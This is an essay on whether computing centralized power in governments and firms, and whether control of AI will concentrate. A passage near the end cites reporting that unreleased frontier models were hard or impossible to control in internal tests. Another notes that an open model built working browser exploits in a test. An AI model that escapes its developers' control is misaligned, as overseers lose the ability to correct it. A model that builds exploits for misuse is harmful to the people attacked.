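The government has lost other cases. Immigration officers asked the tax agency, the IRS, for the addresses of as many as 1.28 million people. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS accepted requests with any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode. The IRS had shared 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped it. On 8 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the judge's decision under a tax privacy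 law Congress passed after the Watergate scandal.

Judge Sooknanan also ruled on 9 October that the Justice Department's collection of voters' personal information was unlawful. The department appealed, and on 2 November she refused in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) to suspend her ruling during the appeal.

Privacy groups have had less success elsewhere. Several sued over the access to records that agencies gave the Department of Government Efficiency, a group Trump set up to cut spending. IAPP's *Conflicts over data are battles for power* quotes the appeals judge Julius Richardson, who held that the Privacy Act does not stop agencies from sharing records with government employees who have a "good reason" to see them. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a judge in New York declined to stop the federal health department from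 sharing aid recipients' data with Homeland Security.

### Was the limit technical or legal?

In 1965 there were technical, legal and political obstacles to pooling the agencies' data. The tapes were hard to combine, many agencies had promised to keep people's answers confidential, and agencies did not want to cooperate. Kaysen's task force complained of "inter-agency jealousies", which were much like the rivalries between Soviet ministries that weakened OGAS.

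By 2025 there was little technical obstacle to linking government records. Homeland Security connected its SAVE system to Social Security records in only two months, without building a central data bank. When a state submits a voter's details, SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, which searches its own files and sends back the result. Dunn had seen in 1965 that the ability to link records mattered more than where the government kept them.

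This suggests that law and agency practice had become the main limits well before 2025. People on both sides of the dispute now want to change the law. *H.R. 6749* (2025), a House bill, would make Trump's order permanent. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Trahan, 2026) describes an effort to reform the Privacy Act after officials gained access to personal data.

But the law often works slowly. The courts stopped the IRS only after it had handed over the addresses, and states had checked tens of millions of registrations before anyone ruled on SAVE. A legal limit can also disappear without any change in technology, when a court finds an exception or Congress writes one.

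Accuracy still depends on technique. The Supreme Court accepted that Social Security files did not correctly show that one Louisiana voter had become a citizen. SAVE could find her record in seconds, but she would still have had to send in proof of citizenship to stay registered.

The critics of the 1960s were right that the government would eventually link its files for purposes other than research. The evidence shows that the government is increasingly able to find particular groups, such as people immigration officers want to deport, but not that linking files has given it general control over individuals.

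### The forecast that chips would weaken states

By the 1980s many people expected computers to have the opposite effect. Gilder (1989), in *Decentralism in Information Technology*, an extract from his book *Microcosm*, based this forecast on the cost of connections. A connection inside a chip cost a few millionths of a cent, a wire on a circuit board about 10 cents, and a link between computers thousands or millions of dollars. Putting as much computing as possible on single chips was therefore cheapest, and individuals could afford chips. Gilder concluded that computers would remain mainly personal, and that power would move from large companies and the state to individuals.

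Politicians made the forecast too. In June 1989 Ronald Reagan, who had just left the presidency, said in London that the "David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarian control. In March 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

Gilder and Clinton predicted the same result from opposite assumptions. Gilder's argument required links between computers to stay expensive, while Clinton expected a network so cheap and widespread that no government could police it. By 2000 the links had become cheap, which removed much of Gilder's reason for expecting large central systems to lose. Cheap links help people reach one another, but they also help a government collect information from everyone's machine.

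### Did the internet weaken governments?

Espen Geelmuyden Rød and Nils Weidmann (2015) found in *Empowering Activists or Autocrats?* that, between 1993 and 2010, the internet spread more in autocracies that worked harder to control public opinion. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the internet threatened autocrats, because those most afraid of public opinion should then be slowest to let it spread. They also found no sign that its spread made a country's institutions more or less democratic afterwards.

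This is fairly good evidence against Clinton's forecast for those years, but national averages can hide what happened in particular places. The data also end just before the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010.

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of mobile internet coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries, from 2008 to 2017. Because regions got coverage at different times, the study could compare changes in opinion between regions of the same country.

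Approval of the government fell as mobile internet coverage spread, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The drop was larger where newspapers and television were censored but the internet was not, presumably because more of what people read online was new to them. After the Panama Papers leak of 2016 exposed politicians' offshore companies, people in regions with mobile internet became more likely to think their government was corrupt.

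A government can lose approval without the state losing power. As internet coverage spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, while other opposition parties did not benefit. Voters used the internet to replace the people in charge, but this did not weaken the state.

The best evidence that networks can help people challenge an undemocratic government comes from Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, 2020) studies the protests that followed the disputed election of December 2011 by comparing cities where VK, Russia's main social network, had more or fewer users.

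Cities with more VK users might have protested more anyway, for instance because their residents were younger. VK's founder had first recruited users among fellow students at his university in St Petersburg, so VK spread early to the cities those students came from. To isolate VK's effect, the economists compared these cities with the home cities of students who had attended a few years earlier or later. A 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

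VK seems to have worked by making protests easier to organize. It did not turn its users against the government, and support for the government was higher where VK was more popular.

### How rulers used the same networks

China's censors acted as if they had reached the same conclusion about what makes a network dangerous. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could read them. When they checked the posts again, censors had removed about 13%.

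Censors mainly removed posts about events that could bring crowds together, whichever side the writer took. Posts that criticized the government were no more likely to be removed than posts that praised it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, shoppers in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that iodized salt protected against radiation. Censors deleted many posts about the rumour, although it had little to do with politics.

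A government that leaves criticism online can learn which local officials are unpopular while making it harder for their critics to meet. But King, Pan and Roberts could not count the posts that people were too afraid to write. In a later experiment, published in 2014, they submitted their own posts to 100 Chinese sites and got similar results.

Censorship can work even when people can easily get around it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free software for reaching blocked websites. Access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news. Those who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it afterward and became more critical of the government.

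Surveillance goes further, because a government can use it to identify whom to arrest. Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from dictators' long-standing problem that people hide their opposition. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of a county's 100,000 residents would lead an uprising, but the government does not know which. It could spend an extra $20 per person on schools and clinics to try to keep everyone content, at a cost of $2 million. If a surveillance system that costs $500,000 identifies the 200, arresting them may be cheaper. The government can then cut the extra spending, which could leave even loyal citizens worse off.

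Xu tested the theory in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. After introducing them, county governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The comparison is valid only if the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, and they might not have if some bought the systems because they were already planning a crackdown.

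In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

The study used the weather to test whether the purchases worked. People protest more when the weather is pleasant, and the police cannot affect the weather. In places that had bought more of the technology, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This makes it more likely that the technology reduced protest, though these places may have hired more officers at the same time. The data also come from news reports, so part of the drop could be protests that journalists no longer covered.

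### How quickly did rulers adapt?

Networks helped challengers most when the networks were new and the government neither owned nor censored them. In Russia this period was fairly short. The social network VK opened in 2006 and helped protesters in 2011, but by 2014 its founder had left and businessmen close to the Kremlin controlled it. China began building its police surveillance network, the Golden Shield, in the late 1990s, a few years after it joined the internet and before most Chinese people were online.

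Egypt's government had prepared less. In January 2011, a few days into mass protests, it shut off nearly all internet access for five days. President Hosni Mubarak still lost power within two weeks, though the army's decision not to save him probably mattered more than the shutdown.

A government that shuts down a network also loses the information it could gather by monitoring it. Anita Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, classified records of government killings in the Syrian civil war as targeted at particular people or indiscriminate. A larger share were targeted where the internet was available than where the government restricted access. A government that can monitor a network therefore has a reason to keep it running, which may help explain why autocrats in Rød and Weidmann's data let the internet spread.

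Even in China the adaptation was incomplete. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu, 2024) used 13.2 billion posts to measure how much people communicated online between cities. Between 2009 and 2017, protests and strikes spread more readily between cities with closer online connections, even though the government censored posts and few posts openly helped organize the events. The protesters usually had limited grievances, such as unpaid wages or pollution, so this is weaker evidence that social media threatened the central government.

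Other governments may now be able to adapt faster, because they can buy systems China has already developed. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and his co-authors found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years when they faced unrest. They found no such pattern in imports of AI from the United States.

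## Why did the forecasts miss?

Clinton was wrong about the internet partly because he did not consider that governments could choose how to use it. People who forecast how computers would change organizations often made the same mistake, along with several others. But their forecasts are hard to judge for accuracy, and opinions of the most famous forecast have changed several times.

### Changing verdicts on the 1958 forecast

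Emery's *The Impact of Information Technology on Organization* (1964) called Leavitt and Whisler's article one of the earliest and most perceptive on the subject, and agreed that computers would centralize firms. Leavitt himself was more cautious two years later, when he and Klahr wrote that information seemed to be moving to the centre, but that decisions were less clearly following it and middle managers had certainly not disappeared.

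In the 1970s, Drucker wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that "very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely" as the forecast that middle managers would disappear. The number of middle managers had started to boom just as the forecasts came out. In *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, Scott Morton and Rockart (1983) looked back over almost 25 years and found little published evidence that Leavitt and Whisler had been right.

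Then large companies began cutting managers. In November 1988 Lynda Applegate, James Cash and Quinn Mills wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that the 1958 predictions seemed "downright visionary". They cited an estimate that organizations had shed more than a million managers and staff professionals since 1979. But two months earlier, Rockart and Short (1988) had written in *Information Technology and the New Organization* that the effect of computers on organizations still puzzled researchers and managers. By 2003 Kraemer and King thought that some of the predictions had come true but the expected hourglass shape, with few managers in the middle, had not appeared.

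Whether the forecasts missed also depends on which managers one counts, because large companies can cut managers while the rest of the economy adds them. According to Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), the number of US managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014. Total US employment grew by about 45%.

The number of managers can rise even when computers replace some of their work. Suppose computers take over 30% of the work of a firm's 100 managers, but the firm grows until it has twice as much managing to do. It now needs 140 managers instead of the 200 it would have needed without computers. Someone who only counted managers would conclude that the forecast was wrong.

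The 1988 verdict has the opposite problem, because it may credit computers with cuts they did not cause. One of the two companies that Applegate, Cash and Mills described, a large oil company, cut its management by 40%, and within weeks its president asked for a better control system. That system then did the work of scores of analysts and middle managers. It may have helped the company manage without them, but it came after the cuts.

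### More control and more local decisions

Applegate, Cash and Mills thought Leavitt and Whisler had failed to foresee that small computers would let companies strengthen central control and local decision-making at the same time. Senior managers who could see results every day or every hour no longer needed rigid rules to keep line managers on track. The remaining line managers had fewer routine tasks and more responsibility.

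Emery had objected to a similar argument in 1964. He reasoned that top managers watch subordinates closely only if they intend to judge the work, and that a subordinate who may take only the "right" actions has little freedom. He proposed measuring centralization by how many options higher levels leave open to lower ones. A plant scheduler given only a monthly total for each product line can choose among a huge number of daily schedules, but having to follow detailed procedures as well may leave only a few. Emery admitted that nobody could count these options in practice, and that his definition ignored how much each choice mattered.

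The article describes the oil company's new systems but not what happened when a line manager did something the president disagreed with, which we would need to know to settle the question. Applegate, Cash and Mills were right about the company if the president usually let the manager's decision stand. If he usually stepped in, the line managers had more work but not more authority.

### The "cluster" organization

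The three also made a forecast of their own, that some companies would become "cluster organizations", in which people form a group to solve a problem and disband when they finish. A database of skills would help choose the members, who might live far apart and never have met. Leadership would rotate, so management would become a part-time job. The information systems would become the stable part of the company as people came and went. Their example of a similarly flexible organization was NASA's Manned Space Flight Center, which changed its structure 17 times in its first eight years.

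The forecasts were more accurate about computers than about organizations. They correctly predicted wireless connections, chips with more than a billion elements, and book-sized computers with the power of a 1988 workstation. But companies generally did not get by with fewer managers, and most kept their hierarchies. Leavitt later wrote a book about why hierarchies survive. Time's *Executive Summary* reports his view that they breed distrust, toadying and distorted communication, but persist even though people keep predicting their end.

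It is hard to say exactly how wrong the cluster forecast was, because Applegate, Cash and Mills said only that this form would be possible and "maybe even prevalent", and that other companies would stay as they were. A few examples would be enough to confirm the weaker claim, that the form would be possible.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: decisions move to the top | They did in life insurance, but results elsewhere conflict | Right in some places |
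| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: a top group plans the work of a diminished middle | Middle managers multiplied for decades, then many large companies cut them | Mostly wrong |
| Simon, 1960: machines technically able to do every job by 1985 | They were not | Wrong about the date |
| Anshen, 1960: people keep setting goals and finding problems | They did throughout the period studied | Right |
| Burlingame, 1961: computers can support local decisions | Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP | Right |
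| Leavitt, 1963: information and big decisions collect at the centre | Information moved more clearly than decisions | Half right |
| Drucker, 1988: under half the levels and at most a third of the managers by 2008 | Large firms removed some senior layers, but managers multiplied nationally | Partly right about direction, almost certainly wrong about size |
| Applegate, Cash and Mills, 1988: clusters become possible, perhaps prevalent | Hierarchies persisted | Wrong if it meant most firms |
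| Agre, 1994: operations spread out while the centre gains power | Headquarters gained specialists and better monitoring | Plausible, but hard to test |
| Malone, 1997: decisions move up, then down | Intranets still went with less local autonomy in the 2000s | Undecided, with no deadline |

Burlingame did well partly because he claimed less. He argued that firms could use computers to support local decisions, not that most would. Simon and Drucker gave dates, and Drucker also gave numbers, which made their errors easier to see. So the table is not a ranking of who understood computers best.

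### Errors that forecasters repeated

Many people predicted computers' effects from the machines of their own time. Kraemer and King write that people expected mainframes to strengthen hierarchies because they gathered data and expertise in one place, and expected microcomputers to weaken hierarchies. But the same kind of system could have either effect. In 1983 Scott Morton and Rockart saw companies use new databases in opposite ways. Some gave staff throughout the company information that only a few people at headquarters used to have. Others collected data that had belonged to local offices, and central staff used it to issue guidelines and take part in local decisions.

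Forecasters also mistook possible uses of computers for actual ones. Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, criticized designers for assuming that managers mainly lacked relevant information and would decide better once they had it. Neither assumption was necessarily true. Twenty years later, Drucker observed that most people still used computers to do the same calculations as before, only faster.

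Shared electronic calendars show how a use that looks obvious can fail. A magazine review discussed in Kling's *Reading "All About" Computerization* (1994) presented them as a dream come true for busy managers. The calendars work only if everybody keeps their own up to date. Managers gained most because they called the meetings, and they often had secretaries to update their calendars. Professionals without secretaries had to do the extra work themselves.

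Another mistake was to overlook the interests of the people who choose and promote computer systems. Kraemer and King argue that people who expect computers to reform an organization wrongly assume that its leaders want reform. They cite the political scientist Jane Fountain, who at first expected the internet to overwhelm resistance in US federal agencies. After studying the agencies, she concluded that even the most innovative uses usually left political relationships intact. The historian Thomas Haigh describes how corporate systems specialists recast the computer, "rhetorically at least", from a replacement for clerks into an information system for executives, which also made the specialists more important.

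Most forecasters expected computers either to centralize all decisions or to decentralize them all. Emery, and later Zannetos and Sertel, noted that a company can be decentralized at the top and centralized further down. Emery quoted a colleague's half-serious remark that most managers want decentralization to extend down to their own level and no further. Bloom and colleagues later found that different technologies were associated with opposite changes in plant managers' autonomy, so no single forecast about "computers" was likely to be right.

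Finally, forecasters misjudged the pace, usually by expecting change too soon. Applegate, Cash and Mills thought that the time from basic research to commercial use had fallen from 30 years to between 10 and 15. They described an early neural network, a program that learns from examples, which could read a child's words aloud with 95% accuracy. They expected that by early in the twenty-first century such machines would help with work that needs insight and judgement. Neural networks that could do a wide range of such work reached ordinary offices only in the 2020s, about 35 years after their article.

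### Why writers keep making these errors

Kling thought many of these errors came from the conventions of writing about computers. He compared "utopian" writing, in which a technology makes society much better, with "anti-utopian" writing, in which it makes society much worse. The two have similar weaknesses.

| | Utopian writing | Anti-utopian writing |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | There is hardly any | One side dominates and the other barely resists |
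| Knowledge | People have the skills they need | Often only an elite understands the systems, or nobody does |
| Problems that technology causes | More technology will solve them | They outweigh benefits that the writer understates |
| Effects | Virtually certain | Virtually certain |

One of Kling's utopian examples is Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980), which presents the spread of small computers as part of building a new civilization. An anti-utopian example is a 1986 article by Abbe Mowshowitz, who expected office computers to impose factory discipline on clerks and gradually take autonomy away from professionals and managers. Kling objected that professionals might resist, and that some had already used computers to make their jobs more interesting.

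The cluster forecast has some of the utopian weaknesses. It predicted that systems would record each person's contribution so that the company could pay for it, but said little about who would decide what a contribution was worth. Leavitt and Whisler were more realistic about conflict, since they expected top managers to want control over middle managers. They gave less attention to how middle managers might resist, for example by using computers to enlarge their own departments, as some city managers' subordinates later did.

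Kling preferred research on how people actually used computers, but he conceded that researchers had no systematic way to study a powerful technology that nobody was using yet. Utopian and anti-utopian writers could at least explore what such a technology might make possible.

### The machines that had not arrived

The third part of Leavitt and Whisler's "information technology", programs that simulate higher-order thinking, had hardly reached business by the 1980s. Klahr and Leavitt wrote in 1966 that such programs were still in the academic background, and the expert systems of the 1980s mostly applied rules that people had written for narrow tasks. Nearly all the studies of firms and city governments therefore tested only the other two parts, fast computers and mathematical methods, which limits how much comfort the failed forecasts can offer about AI.

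This defence is somewhat suspect because people have used versions of it before. Klahr and Leavitt expected thinking programs to spread within a few years. In 1983 Scott Morton and Rockart explained the lack of change by saying that researchers had studied only systems for paperwork, and that a new era was just beginning. If forecasters can always excuse the last failure by pointing to the next machine, no evidence can count against the forecast. Emery joked that any prediction about computers would probably come true eventually if it was imaginative enough.

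The missing third part also doesn't explain every error. Leavitt and Whisler expected recentralization largely because they thought better information would remove top managers' main reason for delegating. Computers and networks could not reason, but they gave headquarters far more information, and decisions still did not consistently move up. This is evidence that firms had other reasons to delegate, though it would be stronger if headquarters had been able to make sense of everything it received.

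The objection most weakens the evidence that middle managers survived and that local people kept the decisions that needed judgement. Those results come from a time when no machine could do that work. When programs could do a whole task, such as payroll or student grants, they often replaced the people who had done it and some of their supervisors.

The machines' inability to reason has much less effect on the evidence about who chooses and controls computers. City officials favoured systems that served their interests, and they would have had the same motive if the machines had been able to reason. The link between software and the growth of large firms doesn't depend on the 1958 forecast either.

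The finding that ERP was associated with more autonomy for plant managers is harder to classify. Garicano's explanation is that better information lets plant managers solve more problems themselves, but this depends on their being the ones who can interpret it. If a program at headquarters could interpret it equally well, the same information might shift decisions to headquarters.

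## Will control of AI spread as control of computers did?

If a program could interpret a plant's figures as well as the plant's manager can, control of the program would matter a great deal. Today a few companies develop the most capable AI models, much as a few companies once made nearly all computers. Computers later spread to almost every desk, and some people expect AI to spread the same way.

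### From mainframes to the cloud

In the mid-1960s IBM had about 70% of the US computer market. It mostly sold and leased mainframes, large machines that each served a whole organization. Grosch's law favoured such machines because it held that larger computers gave more computing power per dollar. Customers also found it hard to leave IBM, because their programs would not run on most other companies' machines. The US government sued IBM for monopolization in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, by which time smaller computers had taken much of the market.

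*Centralization/decentralization cycles in computing* (Peak and Azadmanesh, 1997) traces this change through US computer sales from 1960 to 1996. Mainframes, which typically cost $500,000 to $2 million, made up nearly the whole market until 1964. Commercial minicomputers appeared in 1965, and an early one, Digital Equipment's PDP-8, cost about $25,000. Microcomputers, which include personal computers, followed in the mid-1970s. The three kinds had nearly equal sales by about 1984, and microcomputers led from about 1990.

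Peak and Azadmanesh adjusted the figures for inflation and looked for years when sales rose above or fell below their long-run trend. They concluded that computing had gone through two cycles and was about to start a third.

| Period | Direction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1978 | Centralized | Economies of scale in mainframes |
| 1979–1984 | Decentralized | Cheaper and better minicomputers |
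| 1985–1989 | Centralized | Large shared databases that needed mainframes |
| 1990–1997 | Decentralized | Desktop computers on standard networks |
| From 1997 (forecast) | Partly centralized | Powerful central servers, and the high cost of supporting desktop computers |

Peak and Azadmanesh's forecast was right about the direction. Amazon began renting out computing over the internet in 2006, and many companies have since moved their systems to such cloud services. But Peak and Azadmanesh had expected mainframes to play a significant role, and cloud companies mostly filled their data centres with huge numbers of ordinary servers instead.

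The evidence for regular cycles is weaker. It rests on only two cycles, and microcomputer sales kept growing during the "centralized" late 1980s. Sales figures from different agencies also differed by as much as 40%. Because computers kept getting cheaper, a dollar bought far more computing in 1996 than in 1965, so the sales figures don't show where most of the computing took place.

### Who controlled the smaller machines?

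Sales figures also don't show who controlled the computers. King saw disputes about where to put computers as disputes about control, and pointed out that a central computing department had power over other departments because it could withhold or restrict its service. Small computers threatened that power. By 1980 a complete system with a printer cost less than $6,000, and a large department could often spend that much without attracting attention.

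King describes a printer manufacturer that was considering whether to spend $300,000 on its data centre. It discovered that other departments had spent over $1 million on small computers in the previous year without telling the data-processing department. To avoid the rules on buying computers, a military organization bought diagnostic equipment that the rules did not cover, took out the microprocessors and threw the rest away.

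These departments gained real control over their own computing. But King thought an organization could also distribute its machines and keep control at the centre, for example by deciding which equipment departments could buy. *Centralization vs Decentralization of Information Systems* (Rockart and Leventer, 1976) reviews earlier work that separated three activities, which were running the machines, developing the systems, and planning and managing the whole. Large businesses whose divisions all did the same work usually developed systems centrally and ran them locally. The invented grocery chain also spread out its computers while moving decisions to headquarters.

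Personal computers also moved control from one company to another. IBM built its first personal computer in 1981 around an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and other manufacturers could soon copy it. IBM lost control of the design, while Microsoft sold its operating system to nearly all of those manufacturers. In 1999 a US court found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers had been above 90% every year for a decade. Microsoft decided how the most important software worked on machines that millions of people owned.

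### Reasons to expect AI to spread

Ahn (2026) compares today's AI to the mainframe in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, a Brookings Institution article. He notes that phones and laptops increasingly have chips for running AI models, and that small models are becoming more capable. He expects many people to use "personal AI", which would learn their habits and preferences from data that never leaves the device.

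Ahn accepts that companies will still train the most advanced models centrally, so his forecast is mostly about where people run and adapt AI. Development could stay as concentrated as it is now. Investment firms that all adapted the same underlying model could still share its blind spots, which weakens one of the benefits Ahn expects from personal AI. He worries that firms using the same model would all make the same mistake at once, and he thinks personal AI would make their strategies more varied.

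AI also needs less computing than it used to for the same work. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work AI agents could do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do almost 80% more of this work than a year earlier.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are probably the best reason to expect control to spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of many tests. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175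 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

These lags show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line on a related index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Despite the title, Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. He was right to doubt it, since Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December.

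The size of the lag also depends on the task. In the June issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models had been about four months behind on its general index since January. In the October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

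Still, a model can be useful without being the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that recent open models can do many of the coding and other tasks that raised Anthropic's revenue to over $65 billion a year. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August. That was twice as much as OpenAI processed for outside developers at the end of March.

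Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model can block a customer who tries this, but the developer of an open model can't stop someone who runs a copy privately.

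### Reasons to expect AI to stay concentrated

Someone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so a user would need 13 of them just to hold the model. Most people who want to use the largest open models will therefore rent computing power, as firms once rented time on mainframes.

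The companies that rent out AI computing capacity are few and getting larger. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google held around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's capacity came from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies relied mainly on Nvidia. Google and Nvidia both depend mostly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

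The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them to develop AI. The table gives central estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in units equal to one H100. These estimates are quite uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

| Developer | Capacity used | Who owned most of the chips |
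|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent company, SpaceX |

Like the departments King described, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend on someone else's machines. Some of their suppliers are also rivals. Anthropic, for example, rents capacity from Google and SpaceX, which develop competing models. Contracts and a choice of suppliers give Anthropic some protection, but it would still struggle if several cut it off.

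Cheaper chips may not weaken large AI companies the way cheaper processors weakened IBM. Mainframes lost their advantage when small machines could do the same work for less. An AI developer's advantage comes largely from spreading the one-time cost of research and training over all its users. If chips become cheaper, a small company can train a better model than before, but a large one can use the savings to train an even better model. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

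Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI computing capacity, which leaves a lot that other developers could use. But the laboratories' share may grow a great deal within a few years. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

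Personal computers also spread because a cheap machine was good enough for writing letters or doing accounts. Similarly, a three-month-old AI model may be good enough for a translation agency. That lag matters much more to a company that defends banks against hackers, if the hackers have the newest model. How far control spreads therefore depends partly on how many important uses need the best model.

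The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. Suppose the amount of work a model can do doubles every six months. A developer three months behind then has a model that can do about 71% as much work as the leader's. If AI begins to do much of the research and the doubling time falls to three months, the same lag leaves the follower with a model that can do only half as much. The lag could itself grow if the leader used its best model for research and nobody else had access to it.

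### The models that laboratories keep to themselves

This last possibility has become more realistic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or whether to train new ones at all.

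Most of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom want the companies to slow down and may have chosen what to tell Mills with that in mind. But there is public evidence that such models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over 150 years. In reply to Mills, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

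In the mainframe era, IBM made its money by supplying its large machines to customers who could pay, but an AI laboratory can profit from a model without selling access to it, for example by using it to develop products or better models. Even if a laboratory holds a model back only for safety, its staff can use abilities that nobody else has.

### Access to a model and control over it

Someone can have access to an AI model without any control over it. When people say that AI is spreading, they often mean that more people can use it. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patients' records, for example, could use a closed model through the developer's website, run an open model on rented servers, or run one on its own computers.

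| Who can... | Closed model | Open model, rented servers | Open model, own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut off the hospital's access? | The developer | The cloud company, but the hospital can move to another | No supplier |
| retire the version it uses? | The developer | The hospital | The hospital |
| retrain the model? | The developer, or the hospital if the developer allows it | The hospital | The hospital |
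| decide what the next version learns? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

An open model gives the hospital much more control over the version it has, but no say in the next one. If the developer decides not to publish the next version, the hospital's copy would gradually fall behind. The hospital would still be better off than a customer of a closed model, who can lose the current version too.

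Users could try to get more control by owning a central system together. King discusses Kommunedata, a computing service that Denmark's local governments set up jointly and that nearly all of them used. Its board could appoint and dismiss the director, but King thought the board could not control the service's daily work. In his view, members of such a federation kept control only if they could leave, and many soon wanted to leave.

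### What would show that control is spreading?

Sunyaev, Avital and Lacity (2026), in *From ideology to design*, argue that control of information systems has shifted back and forth, and that decentralization is something people have to design and govern. If so, nobody should assume that AI will decentralize just because computers once did. The number of people who use AI measures only access. Better evidence that control is spreading would include the following:

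- The largest owners' share of AI computing falls. For the five largest, it rose by 8 percentage points in less than two years.
- More developers can train a model close to the best without renting chips from a rival. Rising costs make this harder.
- A larger share of AI work runs on models that users can keep, change and move to another supplier. The growth of companies like Fireworks suggests that this may be happening, but the volume at one company doesn't show the share.
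- More organizations publish strong open models. At present users depend on a few developers, and in early December the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one.
- Open models get closer to the best models inside the laboratories. Nobody outside can measure this unless the laboratories publish test results for models they have not released.

Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If laboratories stopped releasing their best models, open models would eventually overtake the last public closed model, and the measured lag would fall to zero. Control would then appear to have spread, even if the laboratories' private models were further ahead than ever.

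## Does AI remove the reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot?

Firms that bought computers still left many decisions to local managers, partly because no program could do work that needed judgement and partly because, as Hayek argued, people could not pass on much of what they knew. AI weakens both reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that sufficiently powerful AI would make central control more efficient in much of the economy. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

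### Who should own the cafe?

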